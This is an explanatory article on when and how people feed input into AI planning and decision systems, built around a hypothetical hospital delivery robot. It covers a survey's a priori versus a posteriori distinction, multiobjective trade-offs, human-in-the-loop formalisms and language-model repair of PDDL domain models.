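# Human Input to AI Decision Systems: Before Deployment or During Operation

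## What it means to include people before or during operation

AI systems that make a series of decisions, such as delivery robots, driverless cars and scheduling programs, depend on people to choose their goals, supply data, check what they propose and step in when they go wrong. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that deals with choosing sequences of actions, have divided these contributions by when they occur. In *a priori inclusion*, people contribute knowledge, data or preferences to the system's design, planning or learning before it operates. In *a posteriori inclusion*, people give feedback on the system's decisions, or intervene, once it has produced a first plan or begun to run.

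Diligent Robotics's Moxi robot carries medicines from the pharmacy to the wards in more than 25 American hospitals, according to The Robot Report's *Five years of operation shape Diligent Robotics rollout of Moxi 2.0* (2026). Before staff switch on such a robot, they can mark on the floor plan the corridors it must stay out of. Nav2 is an open-source navigation package for robots, and its *Navigating with Keepout Zones* explains how to mark these areas. Someone copies the map of the building into an ordinary image editor, paints the forbidden areas black and saves the result as a "mask" that the software lays over the map. The route-finding program then draws its routes around the black areas. Shades of grey mark places where the robot may go but should preferably not stay.

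Suppose instead that nobody marks corridors in advance. The robot sets off down its usual corridor, and a nurse coming the other way, who has just seen that the far end is full of beds, taps its screen to send it to the other lift. Both people tell the robot which corridor to avoid, but the person with the image editor does so once for all future trips, without knowing what the robot will encounter, while the nurse does so for one trip, based on current conditions.

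The two terms come from a literature survey, *Human-Modeling in Sequential Decision-Making* (Tulli, Vasileiou and Sreedharan, 2024), which writes them as "priori" and "posterior" or "posteriori". The survey classifies each system by whether its makers considered people "purely" during design and decision-making, or whether people could also give it feedback or interact with it while it operated. Read strictly, this sorts whole systems rather than individual contributions. A robot with a painted map that also takes orders from nurses would count as a posteriori, even though people gave it the map early. The survey's a posteriori examples also include methods that involve people after the initial planning stage, so a pharmacist who rejects a route while the robot is still on its charger would also count. This wider reading is more useful because the pharmacist, like the nurse, has something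 definite to react to.

The contrast is older than the terms, and research on optimisation has a related division into before, after and interactive. Kambhampati and Talamadupula (2015), in the conference tutorial *Human-in-the-Loop Planning & Decision Support*, treated planning under safety and interaction constraints that people specify in advance separately from MAPGEN, NASA's planning tool for its Mars rovers, in which people edited the plan directly. Chakraborti's doctoral abstract from the same year, *Planning with Humans in the Loop*, similarly separated a robot that plans around its prediction of what a human commander will need from a system in which people critique or build the plan themselves. More recently, Gojayev and Fortuna (2026), in *A 3D Characterization Framework for Intelligent Sequential Decision Making*, used degrees instead of two categories. They grade the human know-how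 in a method as high, medium or low at seven points across architecture, training and inference (running the finished system). At the last point, validation, "high" means that people inspect the output by hand and correct it after each run, and "low" means that the system does all its own checking.

### How a machine plans or learns a route

A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. It works from a domain model, which specifies what actions exist, when each is possible and what each changes. *Goal Recognition with Timing Information* (Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky, 2023) gives a standard definition of a planning domain as a tuple ⟨S, s₀, A, f, c⟩. For the delivery robot, S is the set of possible situations (where the robot is, what its drawer holds, which doors are open) and s₀ is its starting situation, loaded and parked at the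 pharmacy. A is the set of actions, such as driving to the next junction or calling a lift. The function f gives the situation that results from an action, and c gives the action's cost, which could be measured in seconds. Adding a goal, such as "the insulin is on ward 6", turns the domain into a problem that the planner can solve.

In these terms, painting a corridor black means deleting the actions that lead into it, and painting it grey means adding a penalty to those actions. The nurse's tap can replace the robot's next action without changing the model, in which case the planner will produce the same route again tomorrow.

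Kambhampati and Talamadupula list four assumptions of classical planning: complete descriptions of the actions, fully specified preferences, a world whose objects are all known at the start, and a single round of planning. None of them holds in a hospital. For example, the ward sister knows that deliveries during the drug round are a nuisance and the porter knows that the lift sticks, but neither has told the planner.

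A plan lists the actions for one errand, while a *policy* is a rule that gives the next action in every situation the robot might be in, such as finding the lift full. Robots that learn usually learn a policy. Researchers commonly describe the task as a Markov decision process, which Gojayev and Fortuna define by its states, its actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, the rewards for those transitions, and the goal states. The number of decisions in one run of the task is the *horizon*, written H. If a trip to ward 6 takes 40 decisions, H is 40, and a robot with an independent 1% chance of error at each decision completes about two trips in three without a mistake (0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67).

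One way to obtain a policy is to learn it from *demonstrations*, which are recordings of a person doing the task. For example, someone steers the robot to the wards with a joystick for a week while it logs its sensor readings and the driver's actions. A learning program then fits a policy to the log. The driver may have no further involvement after making the recordings.

A *human model* is the system's representation of what a person knows, wants or expects. Kambhampati, in *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019), divides it into the person's own goals and capabilities, and the person's picture of the machine's goals and capabilities. The first part would include the fact that the nurse wants the insulin before nine and cannot leave the bedside to fetch it. The second would include the nurse's belief that the robot will wait at the door until someone comes. If the robot actually leaves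 after five minutes and models only the first part, it will arrive on time but leave before anyone collects the insulin. Tulli and colleagues add that a model can also cover how people reason from what they know and the words they use. For example, the nurse's "back way" may be "corridor C4" on the map. Most of the papers they reviewed modelled knowledge, and only a few modelled vocabulary.

They also separate three roles a person can have. A supervisor or teacher oversees the machine and gives it feedback or guidance, like a logistics manager who watches the fleet on a screen and calls a robot back. To do this well, the manager needs an accurate picture of what the robot knows and can do. A teammate works with the machine towards a shared goal, like a porter who loads the drawer, and each has to anticipate the other. An end-user receives the service, and the most important requirement is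 that the system represents the end-user's goals correctly.

The same person can hold more than one role. In the trial described in *Nurses’ Evaluation of a Service Robot for Inpatient Care*, the participant playing the nurse chose the room in an app, typed in the list of items, loaded the tray and started the run, which combined instruction with shared labour. Another participant, playing the care recipient, confirmed the handover by voice or touchscreen. A person in a single role can also give input at different times. For example, a manager can paint the map before operation and call a robot back during it.

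### What the survey placed on each side

Tulli and colleagues wanted to establish what researchers mean by "human-aware" AI, and timing was one of several categories they used to sort the papers. They searched Semantic Scholar, a database of scientific papers, for computer science work from 2020 to 2023 that combined "human" with terms such as "aware", "compatible" or "modeling", and with "plan". They included only papers from AAAI, IJCAI and ECAI, which are general AI conferences, and ICAPS, which covers planning and scheduling. The search returned 312 papers. Screening by title, abstract and full text reduced these to 66, and a second round, in which at least two of the three authors had to find a paper relevant, left 46.

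Their main example of a priori inclusion is Zhang and colleagues' work on goal recognition, the task of inferring what someone is trying to achieve from what they do. Most programs for this task use only the person's actions, but Zhang and colleagues' program also uses the pauses before them. Suppose a player in a board game makes a move that fits an easy goal and an ambitious one equally well. A long pause beforehand suggests the ambitious one. The program scores each candidate goal by how probable the observed actions and thinking times would be given that goal. To estimate how long a person with that goal would think in a given position, the researchers assumed that people search ahead before they move and take longer when the two best moves look about equally good. People are included through this assumption, which was written in beforehand, and the players never talk to the program.

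The survey's other a priori cases fit the category more loosely. A 2021 method by Ghasemi and colleagues computes several different plans so that one may suit unstated preferences. A 2020 conversation planner by Xu and colleagues uses human-inspired strategies to keep a chat coherent and close to the user's interests. A traffic simulation by Zheng and colleagues is harder to classify because its design includes human preferences from the start, but it also takes in feedback indirectly over repeated rounds.

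The survey names one example of people refining a system's behaviour after its initial plan, and it fits badly. *Towards Collaborative Plan Acquisition through Theory of Mind Modeling in Situated Dialogue* (Bara, Ma and colleagues, 2023) studies pairs of players in a block-building game. Each player received only part of a recipe, so the two had to pool what they knew by text chat. The researchers then trained models to predict which steps each player was missing, using the chat, the video and one player's partial plan. On F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both misses and false alarms, the models reached 71 to 75 for the partner's missing steps but only 17 to 21 for the player's own. The data came from 160 sessions between two humans, so although the plan changes through conversation, nobody in the experiments corrects a running AI system. Bara and colleagues leave open how to apply the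 models to conversation between people and machines.

Tulli and colleagues place explanation methods in both categories. They count a method as a priori if it makes the plan itself easier to understand, and as a posteriori if it generates a formal explanation of the system's decisions. They seem to have cited the wrong paper for the a priori kind. *PHASE* (Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues, 2021) presents a dataset of animated social scenes for testing machine perception. Two other papers in the survey's bibliography, one on self-explaining plans and one on measures of interpretability, have titles that fit the description.

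Newer work illustrates the split better. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) extends standard planning methods to produce legible plans, which make it easier for an observer to tell which of several goals a robot is pursuing. A legible delivery robot might cross to the ward 6 side of the hall early, even though this adds a few metres to its route, so that staff in ward 5 can tell sooner that it is probably not coming to them. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) covers explanation afterwards. When a user asks the paper's assistive robot a question, a language model predicts where the user's understanding of the situation differs from the robot's and explains the difference, an approach that planning researchers call model reconciliation. The explanation gives the person information but does not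 by itself change what the robot does. It includes people mainly because someone who understands a decision can object to it.

The survey supports little more than a vocabulary. ICAPS's *HAXP* (2024) lists it among the papers of a one-day workshop in Banff, and only a few of its paragraphs cover the distinction between including people before and during operation. Tulli and colleagues do not count how many of the 46 papers fall on each side or test which side works better. They list only eight papers with user studies. Most of the papers treat the person as an end-user, which Tulli and colleagues suspect is partly due to their choice of conferences or keywords, since robotics and multi-agent venues would probably have yielded more supervisors and teammates. A search that requires the word "plan" is also likely to miss work in which a person corrects a learned policy, which is a large part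 of a posteriori inclusion in robotics.

### What each choice costs

Input given before operation can be reused with little effort. In Nav2's hotel example, one mask can serve all rooms of the same shape. At the hospital in *Impact of smart and digital transformation on pharmacy intravenous admixture services*, staff put packs of infusion products into a robot's delivery boxes and pick the department on a screen. The robot then follows preprogrammed routes, so nobody has to plan its path for each trip.

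The people who drew those routes, though, had to guess at future conditions. In the design sessions behind *Towards Considerate Embodied AI* (2026), one participant said of emergency departments, "The aisles become narrow when it gets busy and gurneys line the halls." Another had seen nurses walking sideways. A corridor that was wide enough when it was mapped may be too narrow on a Saturday night, but closing it permanently would force detours even when it is quiet. Zhang and colleagues' software also relied on an assumption. How much the thinking times helped their program depended on how closely its assumed model of a player matched the player who had produced the pauses.

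The nurse in the corridor can see the beds and doesn't have to guess about them. But the nurse has to be there, react before the robot blocks the passage, and be right that the other lift is working. The nurse's knowledge is also lost after the trip unless someone adds it to the map or the next design. Diligent made such a design change when it altered Moxi's handles after feedback from nurses and pharmacy teams.

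Even ensuring that a person is available can be difficult. *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* (Siwek and Świetlicka, 2026) simulates hospital deliveries using 33,079 recorded transport requests from the University Medical Center Freiburg. Every robot delivery in the simulation needs people to load the robot, receive the goods and, for some loads, clean up. One dispatch rule forecast this work before choosing between a robot and a human transporter, yet it started 46% of its robot missions when no transporter was idle, compared with 18% when robots were assigned at random. The rule aimed to prevent late deliveries, and presumably robots scored best on that measure when all the transporters were busy. A stricter rule, which sent a robot only if an idle worker could serve it, halved the calls to staff and reduced lateness, mostly by sending fewer robots.

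The workers in this simulation load and unload but do not correct routes, and the handling times are assumptions. Correcting a route, like loading, would require a free person, though, and the fewest people are probably free when gurneys fill the corridors and corrections would be most useful.

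## How to sort the human inputs of a given system

Listing a system's human inputs one by one is more informative than giving the whole system a single label. A hospital's delivery robot, for example, may depend on a dozen people, and one label would hide most of what they do. The four questions to ask about each input are when it arrives, whether the system can act without it, whether it changes one decision or all later ones, and who has the final say.

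### Four questions for each input

The most useful reference point for timing an input is the decision it affects. An input is a priori if the person gave it before the system produced the plan or action, and a posteriori if the person was responding to that plan or action. A rule that a nurse types in on the robot's hundredth day of work is therefore still a priori for the trips on day 101.

One way to test whether a system can act without an input is to consider what it would do if the person stayed silent. A robot waiting for a pharmacist's approval would stay where it is, while a robot whose manager is only watching a screen would drive on. *From Proposal to Execution* (2026) separates three things a robot can do with an action it has selected: carry it out, suggest it to a person, or propose it and wait for authorisation. Adding a time limit to the third option can remove the need for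 approval. If the robot leaves after thirty seconds without an answer, the pharmacist has had a chance to object, but the robot can act without a reply.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) similarly grades whole systems by the user's role, from an "operator" who directs every action to an "observer" who can read the logs and press an emergency off switch. A whole-system grade can mislead. For example, a robot that drives itself everywhere except through one fire door, which a person must open, would look highly autonomous even though every trip through that door would fail without the person.

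The way to tell whether an input changes one decision or many is to check what the system would do in the same situation tomorrow. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) gives the example of a person who delays a single order in an automated warehouse until a storm has passed. The next order goes out as usual. In another of its examples, a route planner avoids a certain road so that people can see whether rush-hour transport gets faster. This input is harder to classify because the change is temporary, but people would presumably keep it if it worked.

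Who has the final say is the hardest of the four to establish. In *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2025) compare two systems that look alike. One recommends videos, and people correct it when it shows something inappropriate. The other warns a doctor who has prescribed steroids that the patient is diabetic, and the doctor decides whether to change the prescription. The researchers call the first system human-in-the-loop because the AI makes the decision, and the second AI-in-the-loop because the doctor does.

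The difference affects how to test each system. The recommender can be judged largely by its accuracy, but Natarajan and colleagues would judge the medical system by whether patients do better when the doctor has the AI's help. They group computing a route with the recommender, and driving through dense city traffic with a human at the wheel with the medical system.

The person with authority on paper may not have it in practice. *Harder Than the Task* (2026), which describes how to label the organisational difficulties in AI benchmark tasks, therefore records "formal" and "real" authority separately. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes a court case that involved this difference. The credit-scoring company SCHUFA calculated how likely people were to repay a loan, and banks decided whether to lend. The banks relied on the scores so heavily that in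 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union treated the scoring itself as a solely automated decision, which EU data protection law generally prohibits. Counting how often people overrule a system is a reasonable first check on real authority, but it isn't conclusive, because a clerk who never overrules a score may be getting good scores.

### Four cases that are hard to place

Developers often train AI models on preference ratings. People compare pairs of outputs and mark the better one, and a training program adjusts the model to produce more outputs like it. The ratings are a priori input even though they respond to outputs the model has already produced, because nobody carries out those outputs and the ratings come before every decision the finished system makes. The raters influence all of those decisions but have no say in any particular one, because the system runs without them.

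Approving a finished plan is a posteriori input, even though the robot has not moved yet, because the pharmacist is reacting to a particular route. Each approval covers one trip, and the robot cannot leave without it. The pharmacist has formal authority, but someone who approves forty routes a shift may stop reading them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists "meaningless approvals" among the problems designers of such systems still have to solve.

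Corrections that engineers later use for retraining need two entries. Suppose a porter uses a joystick to steer the robot around a trolley, and the robot logs the manoeuvre. The correction is a posteriori for that trip and changes a few metres of driving. If engineers add the log to the training data, it also becomes a priori input to the new policy and may affect every trip. The porter had the final say about the trolley, but the engineers decide what goes into the training data. Until they retrain the policy, the robot will approach the next trolley as it did before.

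A hospital robot usually receives a standing instruction, such as "stay off ward 6 between two and four", after the hospital has deployed it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) places this kind of input in a "specification phase", which occurs during the system's operation but before the agent acts. By the rule above, the instruction is a priori for each trip it applies to. The robot could run without the instruction, which stays in force until someone deletes it.

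It is less clear who has the final say over a standing instruction. If a doctor orders urgent insulin at three o'clock, the ward sister who wrote the rule may be at home, and whoever programmed the robot has already decided whether the order overrides the rule. One remedy is an instruction that calls for a later decision, such as "ask the nurse in charge before entering during these hours". But people seem reluctant to leave much open. Research summarised in *Atlas* (2026) found that they tend to give other people a general aim but spell out the steps for an AI system, because they doubt it will work out what they want.

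### Preferences before, during and after a search

Optimisation researchers used "a priori" and "a posteriori" long before Tulli and colleagues did, but they define the terms relative to the search for a solution. They study searches with conflicting objectives, such as finding a route that is both quick and safe. *Picking a Representative Set of Solutions in Multiobjective Optimization* (2025) describes the usual division. In an a priori method, the person states how much each objective matters before the search, and the program returns one answer. In an a posteriori method, the program computes a large set of solutions, then the person picks one. An interactive method alternates between asking for feedback on some solutions and improving them. A further approach, pruning, reduces a large set to a few representative solutions so that the choice is manageable.

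The set in question is the *Pareto front*. A solution is on it if no other solution is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Suppose the robot has three routes to ward 6, each with a travel time in minutes and a risk score for bumping into people, and lower is better for both:

- A (10, 9)
- B (16, 6)
- C (20, 1)

All three are on the front, since each faster route is also riskier. A common a priori method adds the objectives together using fixed weights. If minutes have weight w and risk has weight 1 − w, the total costs are:

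- A: 10w + 9(1 − w) = 9 + w
- B: 16w + 6(1 − w) = 6 + 10w
- C: 20w + 1(1 − w) = 1 + 19w

B costs less than A only if w is below 1/3, and less than C only if w is above 5/9. No weight meets both conditions, so the planner will never choose B. It will choose C when w is below 4/9 and A when w is above 4/9. Yet a manager who wants the fastest route with a risk of at most 6 would pick B from the list, since A is too risky and C is slower.

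On a graph of risk against time, B lies above the straight line between A and C, with a risk of 6 at 16 minutes compared with 4.2 on the line. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) uses the term *convex hull* for the solutions that some linear weighting can select. B is on the Pareto front but not on the convex hull.

The line also corresponds to something the robot could do. If it took A on 40% of trips and C on 60%, it would average 16 minutes and a risk of 4.2, which beats B. That would suit a manager who cares only about averages, but not one whose limit applies to every trip, because the 40% of trips on A would each have a risk of 9. Hayes and colleagues illustrate the same difference with commuters. Someone with a relaxed employer can make up for a late day with an early one, but someone whose employer fines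 lateness has to be on time every day.

The example is an argument against linear weights, and only partly against stating preferences early. A planner that accepts limits would also have found B if the manager had asked beforehand for the fastest route with a risk of at most 6. But the manager would have had to know that 6 was a sensible limit. With a limit of 5, the planner would have chosen C, and without the list the manager would not have learned that one more point of risk saves four minutes.

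Hayes and colleagues also object that weights leave the choice to the wrong people. Engineers typically guess a set of rewards and penalties, run the system, and adjust the numbers until its behaviour seems acceptable. They see only a few of the possible compromises this way, and they end up making trade-offs that should be left to someone else, such as the government responsible for a reservoir.

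*An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (Quadt, Čule and colleagues, 2026) notes that choosing afterwards takes a lot of computation, because the whole front must be computed first, and that people find it difficult to choose from a long list. It adds that people who state preferences beforehand may know too little about the problem to state them accurately. Interactive methods are meant to avoid the drawbacks of both approaches.

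*Direct Preference-Based Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization with Dueling Bandits* (Huang, Wang and Li, 2025) describes a program that keeps a population of candidate solutions, often more than 100, and sorts similar ones into groups. The person sees one candidate from each of two groups and chooses the better one. After several such comparisons, the program estimates which group the person likes most, searches more in that direction, and repeats the process. Because the program compares groups, the person doesn't have to compare every pair of candidates. However, *ParetoChat* (2026) notes that interactive methods in general still assume that people can give stable preferences in the form the method requires.

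Optimisation researchers call an input a priori or a posteriori depending on whether it comes before or after the search, whereas Tulli and colleagues use the system's first plan or the start of its operation as the dividing point. Picking B from a list is a posteriori in both schemes. A nurse's tap on the screen of a moving robot is a posteriori for Tulli and colleagues, but it fits the optimisation scheme only if it starts a new search, and it is then a priori because it precedes that search. The schemes also differ on the planner by Ghasemi and colleagues, which produces several different plans to cover unstated preferences. The survey lists it as a priori, but to an optimisation researcher it would look like the first half of an a posteriori method.

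### Grading human influence by stage

Gojayev and Fortuna's October 2026 framework grades human influence at seven points instead of splitting it into before and after deployment. The two architecture points are how the system represents situations and how it reasons about them. A hand-drawn map of junctions and doors would count as high human influence on representation, and a network that learned its own representation from experience would count as low. The two training points are the data and rewards that people supply and how closely they steer the learning. The three inference points are the guidance people give for a task, their part in choosing actions, and their part in checking the result. A robot given a destination and a mask of forbidden corridors would get medium for guidance, because people limit its route without dictating each step. If a porter dictated every turn, both guidance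 and decision would be high.

They applied the grades to four programs that solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move discs between pegs and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. All four got a high grade for reasoning, because people had designed the mechanism, and a low grade for decision, because nobody helped to choose the moves.

The grades for the two programs based on language models show how this scheme differs from sorting inputs by when people provide them. Both programs got medium for validation because people had written the test cases that checked their output, and one got high for guidance because of the same test cases. People wrote these tests in advance, but the scheme counts them as input at inference because the programs use them then. A high grade at inference therefore does not necessarily mean that anyone is present while the system runs.

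Some of the grades are inconsistent. The definitions give reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings, as an example of high influence on learning. Yet the language model Gemma gets only medium for learning, on the grounds that its developers used this method. Another program gets medium for learning in the results table but low in the text. The seven points are a useful checklist of places to look for human influence, but the grades are too loose to compare systems that different people have graded.

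### What people can do while a system runs

Chiodo and colleagues consider only what people can do to a running system, not its design or training. They use an idea from computability theory, the study of what machines can compute in principle. In it, a machine can pause and consult an outside source of answers, which in their version is a person. A consultation counts as a "real query" only if the answer can change which outputs are still possible. For example, a request for a person's preference is not a real query if the machine then discards the answer.

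They illustrate the three resulting set-ups with a route planner for drivers. In *trivial monitoring* there are no real queries, and the person can only let the process continue or stop it. The planner shows one route, which the driver can accept or reject. In an *endpoint action* there is exactly one real query, and the answer is the final output. The planner offers several routes and the driver picks one. In an *involved interaction* there is more than one real query, with no limit set in advance. The driver enters "I want to visit my sibling", and the planner asks when, what the driver needs to bring and who else is coming. Later questions depend on earlier answers, and the planner may end up recommending the train.

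A fixed questionnaire is an intermediate case. The answers to twenty yes-or-no questions carry as much information as one choice from about a million (2²⁰) routes, so computationally they are equivalent to the answer to one large question, but a driver would find the twenty questions far easier.

The set-ups measure how much control a person has over what the system does, which can't be determined just by asking whether the system can act without the person's input. A pharmacist who may only accept or reject a single route can keep the robot in the pharmacy all day but cannot send it by another route, so this is still trivial monitoring. If the same pharmacist could choose from the list of routes A, B and C, the choice would be an endpoint action.

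Chiodo and colleagues also sort failures into five categories: the machine's components, the process and workflow, the interface between human and machine, the human, and outside circumstances such as unreasonable laws. They expect the set-ups to fail in different ways. People who can only stop a machine may get tired, trust it too much or lack the courage to halt it. When the outcome depends on a single choice, an unclear screen can lead the person to make the wrong one. Repeated exchanges can wear people down or confuse them about who is responsible for what, and a long series of small questions may make people feel in control without changing the result much.

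Their example of trivial monitoring is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in March 2018. The car had driven itself for 19 minutes with nothing for the safety driver to do. Its software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision but had no category for someone crossing the road outside a crosswalk, and it spent 4.1 seconds misclassifying the person. It warned the driver 0.2 seconds before impact. The driver had been looking down, allegedly at a phone, and took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. The label "trivial monitoring" doesn't fit exactly, since the driver could steer as well as stop the car, but the difference hardly mattered with so little warning.

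The fire at Notre-Dame in April 2019 illustrates an endpoint action. The detection system sent the monitoring office the word "fire" without an exact location. The employee on duty was on his third day in the job. He sent a guard, who climbed to the attic of the wrong building. More than 30 minutes passed between the first detection and the call to the fire brigade. The employee needed the exact location, and Chiodo and colleagues also list too little training, support and power among the failures.

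Chiodo and colleagues recommend involved interaction where possible, because each question reveals something about what the machine is doing and gives the person another chance to change it. They concede that it makes blame harder to assign, because many answers in a long exchange could have caused the harm. They base the failure categories mainly on ethics consultations with more than 25 AI start-ups, with support from published research. They did not count how often each set-up fails, so they support the recommendation with argument and selected cases.

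### The delivery robot's inputs

The table below sorts the inputs of a hypothetical delivery robot. When the robot asks for approval or a choice of route, it always waits for a person to respond. It also always obeys taps on its screen, and engineers sometimes retrain its policy. The last column gives Chiodo and colleagues' set-up, which applies only to input during a run.

| Input | When it arrives | If nobody gives it | What it changes | Who has the final say | Run-time set-up |
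|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden corridors painted on the map | A priori | The robot may use those corridors | All later trips | Whoever maintains the map | None |
| Ratings of recorded drives, used in training | A priori | The robot runs on a policy trained without them | All later trips | The engineers who choose the training data | None |
| "Stay off ward 6 between two and four" | A priori for each trip, though after installation | The robot visits at any hour | All trips in those hours, until someone deletes the rule | The ward sister, subject to exceptions the engineers programmed | None |
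| Pharmacist's yes or no to one route | A posteriori, before departure | The robot waits | One trip | The pharmacist formally, but the planner in practice if approval is automatic | Trivial monitoring |
| Manager's choice among routes A, B and C | A posteriori, before departure | The robot waits | One trip | The manager, within the list | Endpoint action |
| Manager's emergency stop | A posteriori, during the trip | The robot drives on | One trip | The manager | Trivial monitoring |
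| Nurse's taps to redirect the robot | A posteriori, during the trip | The robot keeps to its route | One trip | The nurse | Involved interaction, if the nurse can redirect it repeatedly |
| Porter's steering around a trolley | A posteriori, during the trip | The robot handles the trolley by itself | A few metres of one trip | The porter | Involved interaction, if the porter can step in repeatedly |
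| The log of that steering, used in retraining | A priori for the new policy | The robot keeps its old habits | All later trips | The engineers | None |

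## Building human knowledge into a planner in advance

Before a planner runs, its designers can give it a model of how the world works, advice on how to search for a plan, and predictions about the people nearby. They can also have it produce several different plans, in case people have unstated preferences. A small delivery problem shows how each of these methods works and how it can fail.

The robot is at the pharmacy and has to take insulin to ward 6 and antibiotics to ward 5. Its drawer holds both. Ward 5 is 180 seconds' drive from the pharmacy, ward 6 is 240 seconds away, and the two wards are 60 seconds apart. The domain model contains four actions:

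| Action | Possible when | What it changes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load an item | The robot and the item are at the pharmacy | The item is in the drawer, and the drawer is open | 5 s |
| Shut the drawer | The drawer is open | The drawer is shut | 5 s |
| Drive from one place to another | The robot is at the first place, and the drawer is shut | The robot is at the second place | 60 to 240 s |
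| Unload an item | The item is in the drawer, and the robot is at a ward | The item is at that ward, and the drawer is open | 5 s |

The fastest plan is to load both items, shut the drawer, drive to ward 5, unload the antibiotics, shut the drawer again, drive to ward 6 and unload the insulin. These eight actions take 270 seconds. Delivering the insulin first would take 330.

### Writing and correcting the domain model

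Traditionally, a specialist writes the domain model by hand in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the standard notation for planners. This can be slow even for experts. *SHOP2* (2011), a paper about the planner of that name, mentions a transport problem that took several months to put into PDDL.

Suppose the specialist forgets the precondition that the drawer must be shut before the robot drives. In the flawed model, shutting the drawer takes five seconds and achieves nothing, so the planner leaves it out. The new plan has six actions and takes 260 seconds, which looks like an improvement. Every delivery involves driving, so the planner will omit this step on every later trip and report success each time. People will discover the missing precondition only when vials roll out into the corridor.

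A missing effect is often easier to notice. If the specialist had instead forgotten to write that shutting the drawer leaves it shut, the planner would find no sequence of actions that gets the robot out of the pharmacy, and someone would look for the reason.

A nurse could add the missing steps to each faulty plan, but would have to do so on every trip. *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) proposed correcting the planner's model once instead. GPT-4, then a leading language model, drafted PDDL models for a household robot, a logistics problem and a third domain called Tyreworld, with 41 actions in total. Graduate students who knew PDDL found 59 errors in the drafts. Three were syntax errors, and the rest were factual, such as missing preconditions and effects. In one error, much like the open drawer, the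 action for picking up an object from a piece of furniture did not account for other objects stacked on top of that object.

GPT-4 then corrected the 56 factual errors in response to 59 messages in ordinary English, such as a reminder that an item "is no longer pickupable after being mashed". Of the three extra messages, one repeated a complaint and two dealt with new errors that GPT-4 had introduced.

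With the corrected models, the standard planner Fast Downward found valid plans for 95% of 27 household tasks and all 21 logistics tasks. When GPT-4 wrote the plans itself, it succeeded on 15% of the household tasks and none of the logistics tasks. Checking its plans against the corrected models and giving GPT-4 the errors raised its success rates to 48% and 33%.

Correcting a planning model saves more work the more often people reuse the model. GPT-4 working alone got about 44 of the 48 plans wrong, so correcting them individually would have taken at least that many messages. The draft models for the same two domains contained 55 errors. Correcting the models may therefore have saved little or no effort over 48 tasks, but the corrected models could also be used for many more.

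The experiment also provides little evidence about whether ordinary users could find the errors, since the people who found them could read PDDL. Guan and colleagues argue that checking a model is no harder than checking a plan, because both require keeping the same rules in mind. That is plausible for a thorough check, but a ward sister who reads "load the insulin, drive to ward 6" may simply picture the open drawer. To find the same error in a description of the "drive" action, she would have to notice that a condition is missing.

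Much of the work since then has tried to do without human correction. The first results were discouraging. In *Text2World* (2025), a language model checking generated domain models for errors of meaning was right 55% of the time, close to chance. In an experiment described in *Generating Symbolic World Models via Test-time Scaling of Large Language Models* (2025), graduate students worked with AI-written PDDL drafts that passed basic validation but often lacked proper preconditions.

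Newer systems do much better. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) searches through possible feedback messages for ones that improve a draft, and reports significantly better models. In *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (2026), Liu, Kong and colleagues have a language model draft each action from a short description and check it. Planners then try the whole domain model on one sample problem. If none finds a plan, the language model revises the domain model and the planners try again, for up to three rounds. Across ten domains, planners using the finished models solved 95% of the test problems with DeepSeek-v4-flash as the language model and 93% with GPT-5-mini. On Barman, the domain with the most preconditions and effects, they solved only 47% and 33%, though every competing method scored zero.

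"Solved" in this test means that a planner found a plan using the generated model. The delivery model with the missing precondition would pass, because a missing precondition only makes plans easier to find. Liu and colleagues also compared their models with correct ones and found that, on average, 98% or 99% of the preconditions were present. That is a good score, but in the delivery model a single missing precondition left the drawer open on every trip.

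Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test in *PDDLCoder*, running each plan in a separate simulation that contained the correct rules. Their system wrote models for 106 problems in four domains. Of the resulting plans, 95 worked and nine failed, while the other two problems produced no plan. Language models that planned directly, without a domain model, solved up to 74.5% of the same problems, so they too seem to have improved a good deal since 2023.

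One of the system's tools is a language model that checks the plan, without seeing the PDDL behind it, for steps that contradict the task description or are physically implausible. In a domain about sorting rings onto pegs, for example, plans often included moving a ring that had another on top of it. When Laule and colleagues removed this tool, the number of plans that failed in the simulation rose from 9 to 28. This suggests that a missing precondition is easier to find by examining the resulting plans than by examining the PDDL.

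A checker of this kind can use only general knowledge and whatever the description contains. If one hospital's robots have drawers that swing open, someone has to supply that fact, which they can do with example plans. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (2026) gives a language model a flawed domain model, along with plans that must work and plans that must fail at a particular step. The language model then proposes repairs, each of which adds or removes one precondition or effect.

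A porter could contribute the plan "load the insulin, drive to ward 6", marked as failing at the second step. The flawed model allows that step, so it needs repair. Adding "the drawer is shut" as a precondition for driving would block the step, but a rule against driving with insulin on board would block it too. The porter should therefore also supply a plan that must succeed, such as "load the insulin, shut the drawer, drive to ward 6, unload the insulin".

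A correct model can go out of date. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) notes that experts are still needed to develop a domain model and to maintain it when requirements change. If the hospital puts a badge lock on the door of ward 6, the model lacks a precondition again, and the planner will keep reporting success while the robot waits outside. If the hospital fits drawers that close by themselves, the old plans may still work but waste ten seconds a trip, possibly without anyone noticing. When the same action fails in many different plans, this suggests an error in the model.

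### Advice on how to search

A planner can easily compare both possible sequences of two deliveries. Twenty deliveries to different wards can be made in 20! sequences, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, so designers may add advice about which plans are worth considering.

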